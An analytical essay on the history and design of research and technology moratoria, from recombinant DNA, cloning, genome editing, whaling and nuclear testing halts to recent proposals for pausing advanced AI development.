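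A moratorium is less stable if the people who adopted it mainly wanted to keep control of their field. The influenza researchers who paused in 2012 resumed once they thought they had explained their work, although many outsiders remained unconvinced. Pressure to end a moratorium also grows when waiting means giving up more. After scientists isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, more of them wanted federal money for embryo research, and in 2001 President George W. Bush allowed some funding.

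Exemptions and new techniques can gradually weaken a moratorium while it stays in force. After the International Whaling Commission suspended commercial whaling, Japan kept killing whales under permits for scientific research. Some laws against cloning described only the methods lawmakers knew, so they did not cover methods that scientists developed later.

A newcomer can ignore a moratorium, as the Chinese scientist He Jiankui did when he edited the embryos of twin girls. A new government can also reverse it. In his first month in office, President Clinton asked Congress to lift its ban on funding fetal research.

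### Telling success from failure

One test of whether a moratorium served its purpose is whether the reasons people give for ending it depend on evidence or safeguards obtained while it was in force. If those reasons would have been just as good on the day it began, the delay contributed nothing to the decision.

The recombinant DNA moratorium allowed time for safety work that was still undone in 1974, when nobody had agreed on levels of containment or tested a weakened strain of bacteria. The bird flu pause mostly didn't change the case for resuming, because the researchers made the same argument at the end as at the start, that the work was useful and their precautions were adequate.

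The European suspension of crop approvals is harder to judge. The countries behind it got the stricter rules they had demanded on risk assessment, labelling and tracing. But Herzog and Parson suspect that the suspension reduced conflict partly by exhausting both sides, and nine countries were still blocking cultivation on their own territory about a decade after approvals resumed.

Failing the test doesn't mean that lifting the moratorium was wrong. If a moratorium was a mistake from the start, there were good reasons to end it on the first day, and someone should act on them. The test also means little for a principled-conflict moratorium, because its supporters never wanted the delay to produce an answer.

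### Fetal research and the missing board

Of the several moratorium endings in the American dispute over fetal research, only one passes the test. The dispute began after the Supreme Court legalised abortion in 1973, when the press reported on experiments with aborted fetuses and protesters marched in Washington. Congress created a national commission on research ethics and suspended the research until the commission reported.

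The commission first listed what researchers were doing, and its members found more common ground than anyone had expected. They recommended giving a fetus intended for abortion the same protection as one intended for birth, and allowing research that might benefit the fetus or posed only minimal risk. In 1975, the health department turned these recommendations into regulations and lifted the moratorium, which had given people time to write the missing rules.

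But the regulations also required an Ethics Advisory Board to review riskier projects and all research on in vitro fertilisation. The government set up this board in the late 1970s, then moved its budget to a new presidential commission and let the board lapse in 1980. The requirement remained, so researchers needed approval from a body that no longer existed. Many people called this a de facto moratorium. Cook-Deegan calls it a ban in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history he wrote in 1997 for a federal commission on cloning.

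After that, the rules mostly changed with elections, and none of the reversals followed from a discovery about the risks. Congress passed a new prohibition in 1985 and lifted it in 1993 at Clinton's request. When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, they restored it through the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a clause in the annual spending bill that denies federal money to research that destroys embryos. Congress has renewed the clause every year since. Bush later allowed funding for existing stem cell lines, and President Obama extended it to new ones in 2009, both without changing the amendment.

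Privately funded research continued throughout this period. A 1988 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, quoted by Cook-Deegan, observed that the government had lost its most direct means of influencing research on in vitro fertilisation by refusing to pay for it. A funding moratorium can therefore leave an activity with less supervision than before if anyone else is willing to fund it.

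### Cloning and the choice of reasons

Cook-Deegan wrote his paper because of Dolly, a sheep that Scottish scientists had cloned from an adult cell. Within days of the announcement in February 1997, Clinton barred federal funding for cloning humans, asked private laboratories to hold off voluntarily and gave the new National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to report. The biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, agreed at once. In its letter to Clinton, *Support of Voluntary Moratorium*, it said it shared his wish for a careful examination of the moral issues and urged him to oppose hasty laws that might stop valuable research on cloned cells.

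The commission declared it morally unacceptable to clone a child, but its members had trouble agreeing on the ethics. They relied mainly on the danger to the child's health and recommended a legal moratorium of three to five years. Campaigners at RAFI, now the ETC Group, complained that this reduced a broad moral debate to a question of safety. Their complaint had merit, although the commission could hardly have settled the wider debate in ninety days. Safety problems tend to shrink as a technique improves, so the official reason for the moratorium would have weakened over time while most people's objections stayed the same.

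The scope of cloning restrictions caused as much trouble as the reasons for them. A 1998 Senate bill would have made it a crime to create any human embryo by the method that produced Dolly the sheep, even for medical research. Drug companies and medical organisations campaigned against the bill, and its opponents blocked it with a filibuster. *Stop, Think, but Don't Ban Cloning*, a 2001 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued for a broad scope because once laboratories could produce cloned embryos, a doctor could secretly implant one. The article proposed a moratorium of five or ten years on all cloned embryos as a compromise between permission and a ban.

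A presidential council reached a similar compromise in 2002. All 17 members who took a position wanted to ban cloning to produce children. On cloning for research, seven would have permitted it with regulation, seven would have banned it and three wanted a moratorium. The last two groups formed a majority of ten by jointly recommending a four-year moratorium, though only three of them had preferred one. Members of a coalition like this will disagree again when the moratorium expires.

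Congress never had to face that disagreement. None of the federal cloning bills became law, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. Herzog and Parson think the voluntary moratoria helped calm the public and head off stricter rules. More generally, they conclude that a broad moratorium may stop valuable research, while a narrow one gradually becomes irrelevant as scientists find other methods.

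### Rule-breakers and loopholes

Cook-Deegan concludes that research moratoria generally work, but isolated individuals may violate them. His main example of a violator is Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who broke research rules rather than a moratorium. In July 1980, Cline gave two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and the other in Italy, cells he had treated with recombinant DNA. Four outside experts had called the experiment premature, and his university's review committee rejected it the day after he finished. He had told both patients that he wouldn't use recombinant DNA.

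Cline lost several grants and resigned as head of his department. Cook-Deegan considers this a fitting penalty for someone who probably wanted to enhance his reputation. The same penalty would matter much less to someone with private money and no scientific career. Cook-Deegan thought a moratorium on cloning might mainly have to stop "an egocentric billionaire", and cutting off federal funds would not stop such a person.

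He also thinks scientists will tolerate a short pause much better than a permanent limit, just as racing drivers will hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag. In 1977, while several laboratories were competing to clone the first mammalian gene, two researchers in San Francisco used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The violation began as a misunderstanding, but people in the laboratory learned of the problem weeks before they destroyed the bacteria.

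Even people who want to obey a moratorium may find that its wording no longer fits the research. In 1995, researchers proposed a way to help women avoid passing on faulty mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry some of their own genes and are inherited only from the mother. A doctor would remove the nucleus from a donor's egg, replace it with the nucleus from the mother's egg, and fertilise the result with the father's sperm. The child would inherit the donor's healthy mitochondria, and a daughter would pass them on to her own children.

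The new method makes an inherited genetic change without gene splicing. The NIH committee that reviewed gene therapy had said it would not "at present" consider inherited changes, but its rules covered only recombinant DNA, so the method fell outside them. In Germany, where altering inherited DNA was a crime, the method was very probably illegal, although Cook-Deegan could not see whom the law would be protecting. The American wording was too narrow and the German wording too broad, but the committee could change its policy by announcement, while Germany would have needed an act of parliament. Cook-Deegan therefore prefers a body that reviews cases to a precise legal definition. The weakness of this solution is that a government can abolish the body and still require its review, as the missing Ethics Advisory Board shows.

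### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the resulting person can pass the change on to descendants. An edited gene can reach only the descendants of someone who carries it, so one reckless clinic could do terrible harm to some families but not to the whole world. The case is still useful here because scientists have repeatedly called for a halt and often changed the terms.

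In March 2015, after the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made heritable changes to human DNA much easier, a group of scientists called for a moratorium and a meeting. Hank Greely of Stanford Law School thought this might lead to another Asilomar. At the meeting that December, the organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to create genetically modified children until the safety questions had been resolved and society broadly agreed, but they didn't say who would decide when those conditions had been met.

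In November 2018, at the second meeting in the series, He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos to make twin girls resistant to HIV. He later went to prison in China. By the following March, according to MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019), other groups were looking into using the technology to enhance people.

That month, Lander, Baylis and colleagues proposed more definite terms in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. The 18 signatories came from seven countries and included Emmanuelle Charpentier, who helped develop CRISPR, and Paul Berg, who had led the call for the 1974 moratorium. They wanted to suspend all clinical use for a fixed period; their example was five years, according to Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published*. Researchers could still edit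 embryos in the laboratory as long as nobody implanted them.

According to European Scientist's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing*, the signatories wanted each country to pledge voluntarily, without a treaty, to allow no clinical use unless certain conditions were met, including a compelling medical case and a consensus in society. The CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna criticised the proposal, while The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* defended it as just what the field needed. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Proposed Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing is a Welcome First Step* welcomed it, though the title suggests that the campaigners hoped for more.

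A five-year moratorium from March 2019 would have ended in March 2024. In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for another ten years without heritable human genome editing. Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* describes this as an extension of the earlier moratorium. The International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) gave three reasons in its announcement: there is too little evidence that the technique is safe, it has few medical uses while other therapies are improving quickly, and there is no global agreement on the ethics.

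According to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), the organisations also proposed ways to make the suspension effective, including stronger national laws, no academic or financial rewards for researchers who ignore it, and restricted access to equipment and materials. However, BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the statement has no legal force.

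These organisations were giving up very little because their members mostly work on therapies that make non-heritable changes to a patient's body cells. They also said openly that premature embryo editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. Their safety concerns are still real, but a company that wants to edit embryos doesn't have these other reasons to hold back. In October 2025, an American start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

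The following month, the three organisations responded to news reports about "commercial efforts to normalize" heritable editing. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeats the call for a moratorium but replaces the ten-year term with three conditions for ending it: robust governance worldwide, a compelling medical justification and proof of safety over several generations. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, August 2026) combines a fixed term with conditions. Hunt heads the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, one of the three organisations.

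| Call | When the halt would end |
|---|---|
| Summit organisers, December 2015 | When safety questions are resolved and society broadly agrees |
| Lander and colleagues, March 2019 | After a fixed period, for example five years; then each country decides, under conditions |
| Three organisations, May 2025 | After ten years |
| The same organisations, November 2025 | When there is governance, medical justification and proof of safety over generations |
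| Smith and Hunt, August 2026 | After at least ten years, and when there are governance frameworks and a consensus |

The earliest possible end has therefore moved from 2024 to 2035 and then to 2036. The evidence partly justifies these delays. In June 2026, ISCT drew attention to a report that base editing, a more precise form of CRISPR, corrected some mutations in human embryos but created others. Extending a moratorium because its original question is still open does not mean the moratorium has failed.

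But ten years is too short to produce the evidence ISCT wants, which is long-term safety data from several generations of monkeys or other primates. If a generation takes about five years, monkeys edited in 2026 would have offspring in about 2031 and grandchildren in about 2036, and it would take many more years to see whether the grandchildren stayed healthy. The requirement of medical need may even become harder to meet over time, because every improvement in ordinary gene therapy leaves fewer families who need their embryos edited.

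### A date, a finding or a vote

Each type of termination condition encourages people to behave differently while they wait.

| What ends the moratorium | Advantage | What it invites | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Everyone knows when to prepare a decision | Supporters of the activity wait it out, and opponents ask for another term | Members of the World Trade Organization suspended one kind of complaint about intellectual property for five years, then kept extending the suspension with little discussion |
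| An event or finding | It can match the reason for the halt | Disputes over what counts as enough evidence | Proof that heritable editing is safe over generations |
| A vote | Someone clearly has the authority to decide | Efforts to change who votes | Japan recruited sympathetic countries to the whaling commission |

The designers of a moratorium also have to decide what happens if nobody can agree on whether to lift it. In a lasting dispute, this default may matter more than the condition for lifting it. A draft of Clinton's cloning bill in the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council would have expired after five years, with a report from the bioethics commission due six months earlier. The report would have given Congress something to act on, but if Congress had deadlocked, cloning would have become legal again. The whaling moratorium stays in place during a deadlock, because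 lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes.

A moratorium becomes a ban when nobody can meet its condition. For example, fetal research needed approval from a board that no longer existed. In other cases, only the suspended activity could produce the required evidence. For instance, we could not find out how life on a seeded planet would evolve without seeding one. Heritable editing is a similar case, since ISCT says that even after the primate studies, the results in humans would still be uncertain and ethical concerns would remain. A consensus in society may be just as unattainable. Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?* asks how anyone would know that we were ready.

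Adding conditions makes this worse. Suppose a moratorium requires safety, medical need, governance and consensus, and each independently has an even chance of being achieved within ten years. The chance that all four will be is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6 per cent. In practice the conditions are linked, since proof of safety would make consensus easier, so the real chance would be somewhat higher.

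Some people want a ban and can make an honest case for one. Cook-Deegan objects to a moratorium that really means "a ban I don't want to call a ban". Such a moratorium also discourages the research it is supposed to allow, because few people will spend ten years studying monkeys if no result could change the decision.

Vague conditions are politically useful, since the genome editing proposals would probably have drawn fewer signatures with more exact terms. But a condition that someone could meet would have to specify how many generations of which animals to study, what rate of unintended mutations is acceptable and who would judge the results. It would also have to replace consensus with something people can observe, such as a vote in a national parliament.

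## When has restraint lasted?

A few moratoria, including ones concerning radioactive waste, Antarctic minerals and whales, have lasted for decades, though not always because anyone proved that the activity was dangerous. Halts to nuclear testing have had mixed results: one collapsed within three years, while another has mostly held since the 1990s.

### Radioactive waste at sea

From the 1940s to the early 1980s, countries routinely dumped radioactive waste in the oceans. The London Convention of 1972 banned dumping the most dangerous kind, such as spent reactor fuel, but allowed dumping low-level waste. Low-level waste is less hazardous, but there is so much of it that processing it on land is expensive. Most scientists thought that dumping it did little harm.

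Greenpeace began a campaign against all such dumping in 1978, with support from Spain, the Nordic states and several Pacific island states that dumped no waste themselves. In 1983 the parties to the convention adopted a voluntary moratorium while experts assessed the risk. The experts reached no conclusion about low-level waste in 1985, so the parties extended the moratorium indefinitely and asked a new panel to report by 1993. Herzog and Parson report that this panel found no evidence of significant harm in six years of work. Both sides could cite its findings, because it also stressed the importance of protecting the sea.

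Meanwhile, dumping became politically harder. Britain planned to ignore the moratorium until its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. Japan and the United States came to support a permanent ban. A 1993 report disclosed that the Soviet Union had been dumping waste in secret. That October, Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons in the Sea of Japan. Russia's environment minister replied to critics that the moratorium was voluntary and that Russia had never joined it.

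The parties banned the practice the following month. Russia, China, Britain, France and Belgium abstained, but nobody voted against. Russia at first intended to continue, but changed its plans when Japan promised to help build a processing plant in eastern Russia. It became bound by the ban in 2005.

Governments stopped dumping the waste because they could deal with it on land at a bearable cost, while dumping caused them growing trouble at home and abroad. Evidence of danger played hardly any part in this outcome.

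### Antarctic mining

In 1976 the parties to the Antarctic Treaty agreed to negotiate rules for mining and to suspend exploration and extraction in the meantime. The moratorium was meant to end when the negotiations did. In 1988 the parties unanimously adopted a mining treaty that would have allowed a project only if they agreed that it would do no significant harm to the environment.

By then, environmental organisations were campaigning to make Antarctica a "world park" without any mining. In 1989 Australia and France announced that they would not ratify the new treaty, which could not take effect without all the original parties to the Antarctic Treaty. Their refusal blocked it and led the parties to replace a temporary suspension with a lasting one. The Madrid Protocol, adopted in 1991, suspends all mineral activity except scientific research for fifty years.

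The protocol allows the parties to hold a review conference after fifty years, where a majority could adopt mining rules. The United States also insisted on a clause that lets any party withdraw if an amendment to allow mining fails to take effect within three years. That party may begin mining two years after withdrawing, so once the clause applies, a determined country could be free to mine in about five years.

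So far, no country has had much reason to leave the Antarctic moratorium. Antarctica may be rich in fossil fuels and precious metals, but its mineral potential remains largely unexplored. Herzog and Parson suspect that even a stricter moratorium would not survive the discovery of a very valuable deposit. The Antarctic case therefore shows only that countries will give up wealth they aren't sure exists.

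### Commercial whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986. The decision needed three-quarters of the votes cast. Twenty-five countries voted in favour, seven voted against and five abstained, so the share in favour was

25 / (25 + 7) ≈ 78%.

If two supporters had voted against the proposal, the share in favour would have fallen to 72 per cent and it would have failed. The same rule now protects the moratorium, because its supporters can keep it in place with little more than a quarter of the votes.

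Most members gave up little, because hunters had already driven most commercial whale stocks to collapse and demand for whale products was falling. The countries that still wanted to hunt found ways to do so. Norway had objected within the ninety days the rules allow, and resumed whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission and rejoined with a reservation. Japan hunted under research permits, then left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

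These exits weakened the whaling moratorium but may also have helped it survive, since the countries most determined to hunt whales had less need to overturn it. Catches stayed well below their earlier level. But the moratorium has worked best on countries that no longer wanted to hunt whales.

### The testing halt that collapsed

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hundreds of nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in the 1950s, and people around the world demanded that they stop. When the three countries began to negotiate a test ban in 1958, each suspended its tests. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the American and Soviet moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961.

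The talks stalled over how to detect cheating. Fallout reveals a test in the air, but an underground test can look like a small earthquake. During the moratorium, Time reported that American scientists had reanalysed an underground test from October 1958 and found that existing instruments could not accurately detect explosions below 20 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory, but Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy and might discover that the country had far fewer deliverable weapons than it claimed.

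In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) complained that Soviet experts would not seriously consider the science of detecting underground tests. The American pledge then expired, but the United States did not test again for more than a year and a half. Burr and Montford (2003) describe the pressure on Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, to let the armed forces test small battlefield weapons. France, which was not part of the moratorium, tested its first bomb in 1960.

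In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, and the United States followed two weeks later, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. The Soviet series of some fifty tests would have taken time to prepare, but the moratorium had suspended only tests, not preparations for them. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas, Time reported while Kennedy was deciding whether to resume atmospheric tests. Kennedy now demanded inspections of both tests and preparations.

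Herzog and Parson think the halt still made a treaty easier to negotiate, by showing that the countries could stop testing. The 1963 treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which the negotiators did not know how to verify.

### The testing halt that has held

When the Cold War ended, the nuclear powers had less need for new weapons. The Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October 1990, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, and announced a moratorium the next year. France and the United States followed in 1992. In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions.

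The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a summary from November 2026, counts 35 that have done so. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

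Most nuclear-armed countries have nevertheless refrained from testing. France broke its moratorium in 1995 but restored it after international protests. India and Pakistan last tested weapons in 1998. According to Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*, none of the officially recognised nuclear powers has tested since the mid-1990s, and North Korea last tested in 2017.

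| | 1958–1961 | Since the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Need for new weapons | High and growing | Lower after the Cold War |
| Ways to check weapons without a nuclear explosion | Few | Advanced enough to maintain confidence in existing weapons |
| Detection of underground tests | Poor below about 20,000 tonnes of TNT | Worldwide from about 500 tonnes |
| Treaty | Talks deadlocked | 188 signatures, not in force |
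| Reaction when one country tested | The United States followed the Soviet Union within two weeks | Protests, but no general return to testing |

The figure of 500 tonnes comes from Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty. Chernenko interviewed him in November 2026 for *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*. More than 90 per cent of the organisation's 337 monitoring stations and laboratories are ready. Its designers aimed for a detection threshold of 1,000 tonnes, so the network is twice as sensitive as they planned. The 500-tonne threshold is also roughly one-fortieth of the American estimate from the 1950s.

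Nobody can tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most, because they all changed together. Self-interest also helps explain American restraint. The United States has conducted more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, so it already has more test data than its rivals. Specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up.

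### Where the halt stands in late 2026

On 29 October 2025, President Trump announced on social media that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". His energy secretary, Chris Wright, explained a few days later that this meant "noncritical explosions", which test parts of a weapon without a nuclear blast (Fortune, 2025). One of CNN's sources at the agency that maintains the weapons said that nobody had seen the announcement coming.

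*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump has also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which they deny. In 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at Lop Nur, its former test site, in June 2020. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the seismic data as inconclusive. International inspectors might settle the matter, but the treaty does not allow them to visit a suspected site until it is in force. The United States and China are among the countries that must still ratify it before that can happen.

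Better instruments would make small nuclear tests easier to detect. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, announced that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of such tests (NNSA, 2026). But Floyd says his network will never detect explosions with yields close to zero, and that those will require other ways of building trust.

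In November 2026 the halt was still in place. Floyd warned that a test by any major power could start a "domino effect". Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian diplomat, urged nuclear-armed countries to keep their moratoria, but promised "proportionate" countermeasures if the United States or anyone else tested. On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, had already expired in February.

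The halt therefore depends on each country believing the others are complying. An accusation that nobody can check could end it almost as easily as a real test.

### Technologies that people gave up

Some researchers have also looked for restraint outside treaties, in technologies that people quietly dropped or never built. The computer scientist Bill Joy had raised the idea of such restraint in his 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He thought people could not shield themselves from some future technologies, and that the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". He drew on the history of nuclear and biological arms control. Biological arms control is an awkward precedent, because the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme.

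In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected candidate cases of restraint, in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a strategically promising technology that many at the time thought inevitable. His examples include atomic aircraft, radiological "death dust" and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries began or considered. Maas concludes that restraint is more common than rational self-interest would predict. He attributes only a few cases to genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure.

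AI Impacts uses a narrower rule. It counts a case as a "resisted technological temptation" only if someone had a large incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of harms that would not soon affect them, such as risks to distant people. By October 2023, its researchers had investigated three cases and listed eleven more as plausible.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Explanation |
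|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents served as warnings |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for covid-19 | Ethics boards are held responsible for harm to volunteers more than for harm from delay |

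### Checking the entries

Many of Maas's cases support his point that technologies do not arrive on a fixed schedule, but they involve no temptation to resist. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it. Nobody built mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it is hard to think of a target that would have required it.

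AI Impacts does better on this point because it estimates what was given up in each decision. But most of the value of geoengineering lies in the future, so no government has yet had to turn it down in an emergency. The vaccine trials were clearly tempting, but if the estimate of lives lost is even roughly right, forgoing them is a poor argument for restraint.

Fear of harm is also difficult to separate from cost. Maas says that nuclear-powered aircraft "fell prey to risk concerns and costs", without saying which was decisive. Safety rules make nuclear power stations more expensive, so fear can stop a project by raising its cost. The nuclear power cases also do not fit AI Impacts' own rule very well, since an accident would harm voters in the country that decides.

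The two collections classify Excalibur, an American plan for a missile-defence laser powered by a nuclear explosion, differently. Maas lists it among the projects the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts lists it, without having checked the case, among other technologies that seemed worth having but were not pursued, rather than among its resisted temptations.

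Maas also lists Project West Ford, a plan to use half a billion copper needles as an "artificial ionosphere" for radio communication. He counts it as abandoned, but the United States put needles into orbit in 1963. Dropping a technology after using it is different from deciding not to use it, especially if the feared harm begins with the first use. AI Impacts' unchecked cases include a similar one, the use of nuclear explosions in construction, which both superpowers tried.

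Maas argues that such lists are probably too short, because people remember dangerous weapons and forget the ones nobody built. This is plausible, since a government that considers a weapon and rejects it may leave only a secret memo. However, secrecy can also make a list too long. Anyone who trusted official statements in the 1980s would have wrongly counted Soviet biological weapons and waste dumping as examples of restraint.

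Even a perfect list of successes could not show how often restraint works, because nobody has counted the tempting technologies that people went on to build. If 40 of Maas's candidates survived a careful check, the success rate would be 10 per cent if there had been 400 equally tempting technologies, but 1 per cent if there had been 4,000.

### Conditions that recur

The treaty cases are better documented than the lists, so the table relies mainly on them. "Testing" means the halt since the 1990s.

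| Condition | Cases that support it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Weak profit or need | Dumping, Antarctic mining, whaling, testing | Several cases, and the halt of 1958 failed when the need was high |
| Few capable actors | Dumping, Antarctic mining, whaling, testing | Several cases, but the halt of 1958 involved only three countries and still failed |
| A shared stigma | Dumping, Antarctic mining, whaling, testing | Several cases, though the remaining whaling countries never shared it |
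| Substitutes | Dumping (disposal on land), testing (other ways to check weapons) | Two cases |
| Rules that make the halt hard to lift | Antarctic mining, whaling | Two cases |
| Visible violations | Testing | One clear case, by comparison with 1958 |
| Payment to a country that holds out | Dumping (Japanese aid to Russia) | One case |

The best-supported explanation for lasting restraint is that the technology offered little profit, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain a lucrative one. Similarly, Maas writes that countries that held back on their own often faced a long, uncertain development programme with nothing profitable to sell along the way, and that a single institution often controlled the work.

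Detecting violations seems to matter most when each side would lose something by holding back while a rival cheats, as with nuclear tests. It mattered less for whaling and dumping. Whaling ships are easy to see, but Norway and Japan kept hunting anyway. Other countries moved towards a ban on dumping even though Soviet dumping stayed hidden for years.

Stigma is the hardest condition to create on purpose, because it partly results from restraint. When France resumed nuclear testing in 1995, the major nuclear powers had been announcing moratoria for only about four years, yet the protests were strong enough to make France stop again.

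## What has been proposed and tried for AI?

Restraint has lasted longest where countries had little to gain by abandoning it, but the companies that build advanced AI could gain a great deal. Anthropic, one of the leaders, went public in November 2026 and was soon worth about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Even so, people have been proposing halts to AI research for years, and in 2026 Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, both paused parts of their own work.

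The phrase "AI moratorium" also has two unrelated meanings. In American politics it often means stopping the states from regulating AI. In 2025 some members of Congress proposed a clause that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years without federal rules to replace them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The argument about overriding state laws continues. Other politicians want a moratorium on building data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that this idea was becoming mainstream among House Democrats. It could slow AI by limiting the supply of computing power, but companies could still train whatever they liked in existing data centres.

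### Six proposals

The table covers proposals to restrain AI research itself. "Frontier" models are the most capable at any given time. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has warned about advanced AI for two decades.

| Proposal | Scope | Actors | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger, 2021 | Research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it | Researchers worldwide | The year 2050 |
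| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, or governments if they refuse | A period of at least six months |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support |
| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | Large training runs and some research | States, led by the United States and China | AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk |
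| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet; asks for the tools to slow automated AI development | The US government, as part of an international effort | Not applicable |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The speed at which frontier models improve | Companies, then democracies, then other powers | No date; possibly safety checkpoints for each model |

The first four are moratoria, while the last two would not suspend anything by themselves.

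### Machines that might suffer

The oldest of these proposals concerns the suffering of AI rather than the loss of control over it. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger worried that conscious machines might suffer on a huge scale, an s-risk like the one Soryl and Sandberg see in seeding other planets. His paper *Artificial Suffering* (2021) called for a global moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology", or conscious experience in artificial systems. The moratorium would cover research that directly aims at such experience or knowingly risks it.

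Metzinger's proposed moratorium has a fixed end date of 2050, but its rules could change before then. He also proposed a research programme that would gradually replace the blanket prohibition with more precise constraints based on evidence. That would give people less reason to wait for the moratorium to end.

However, the word "knowingly" would make the rule depend on what developers believe about consciousness rather than on how dangerous their work is. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so a developer who is sure that her systems feel nothing could continue, while a colleague who takes the possibility seriously would have to stop.

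*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, a 2024 reply to Metzinger, rejects his whole argument as it stands and accuses him of a category error, the mistake of treating one kind of thing as if it were another. If machines are not the kind of thing that can suffer, the moratorium would prevent no suffering. But philosophers disagree about whether machines can suffer, and Metzinger's proposal is meant for people who are unsure.

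### From a six-month pause to a draft treaty

The idea of pausing AI became famous in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. They asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, and to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

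No major laboratory paused, and no government required one to. The pause would have been hard to enforce because the letter defined its scope only by how powerful a system was, which developers cannot know exactly until they have trained it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

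In October 2025 the same institute published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such AI could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

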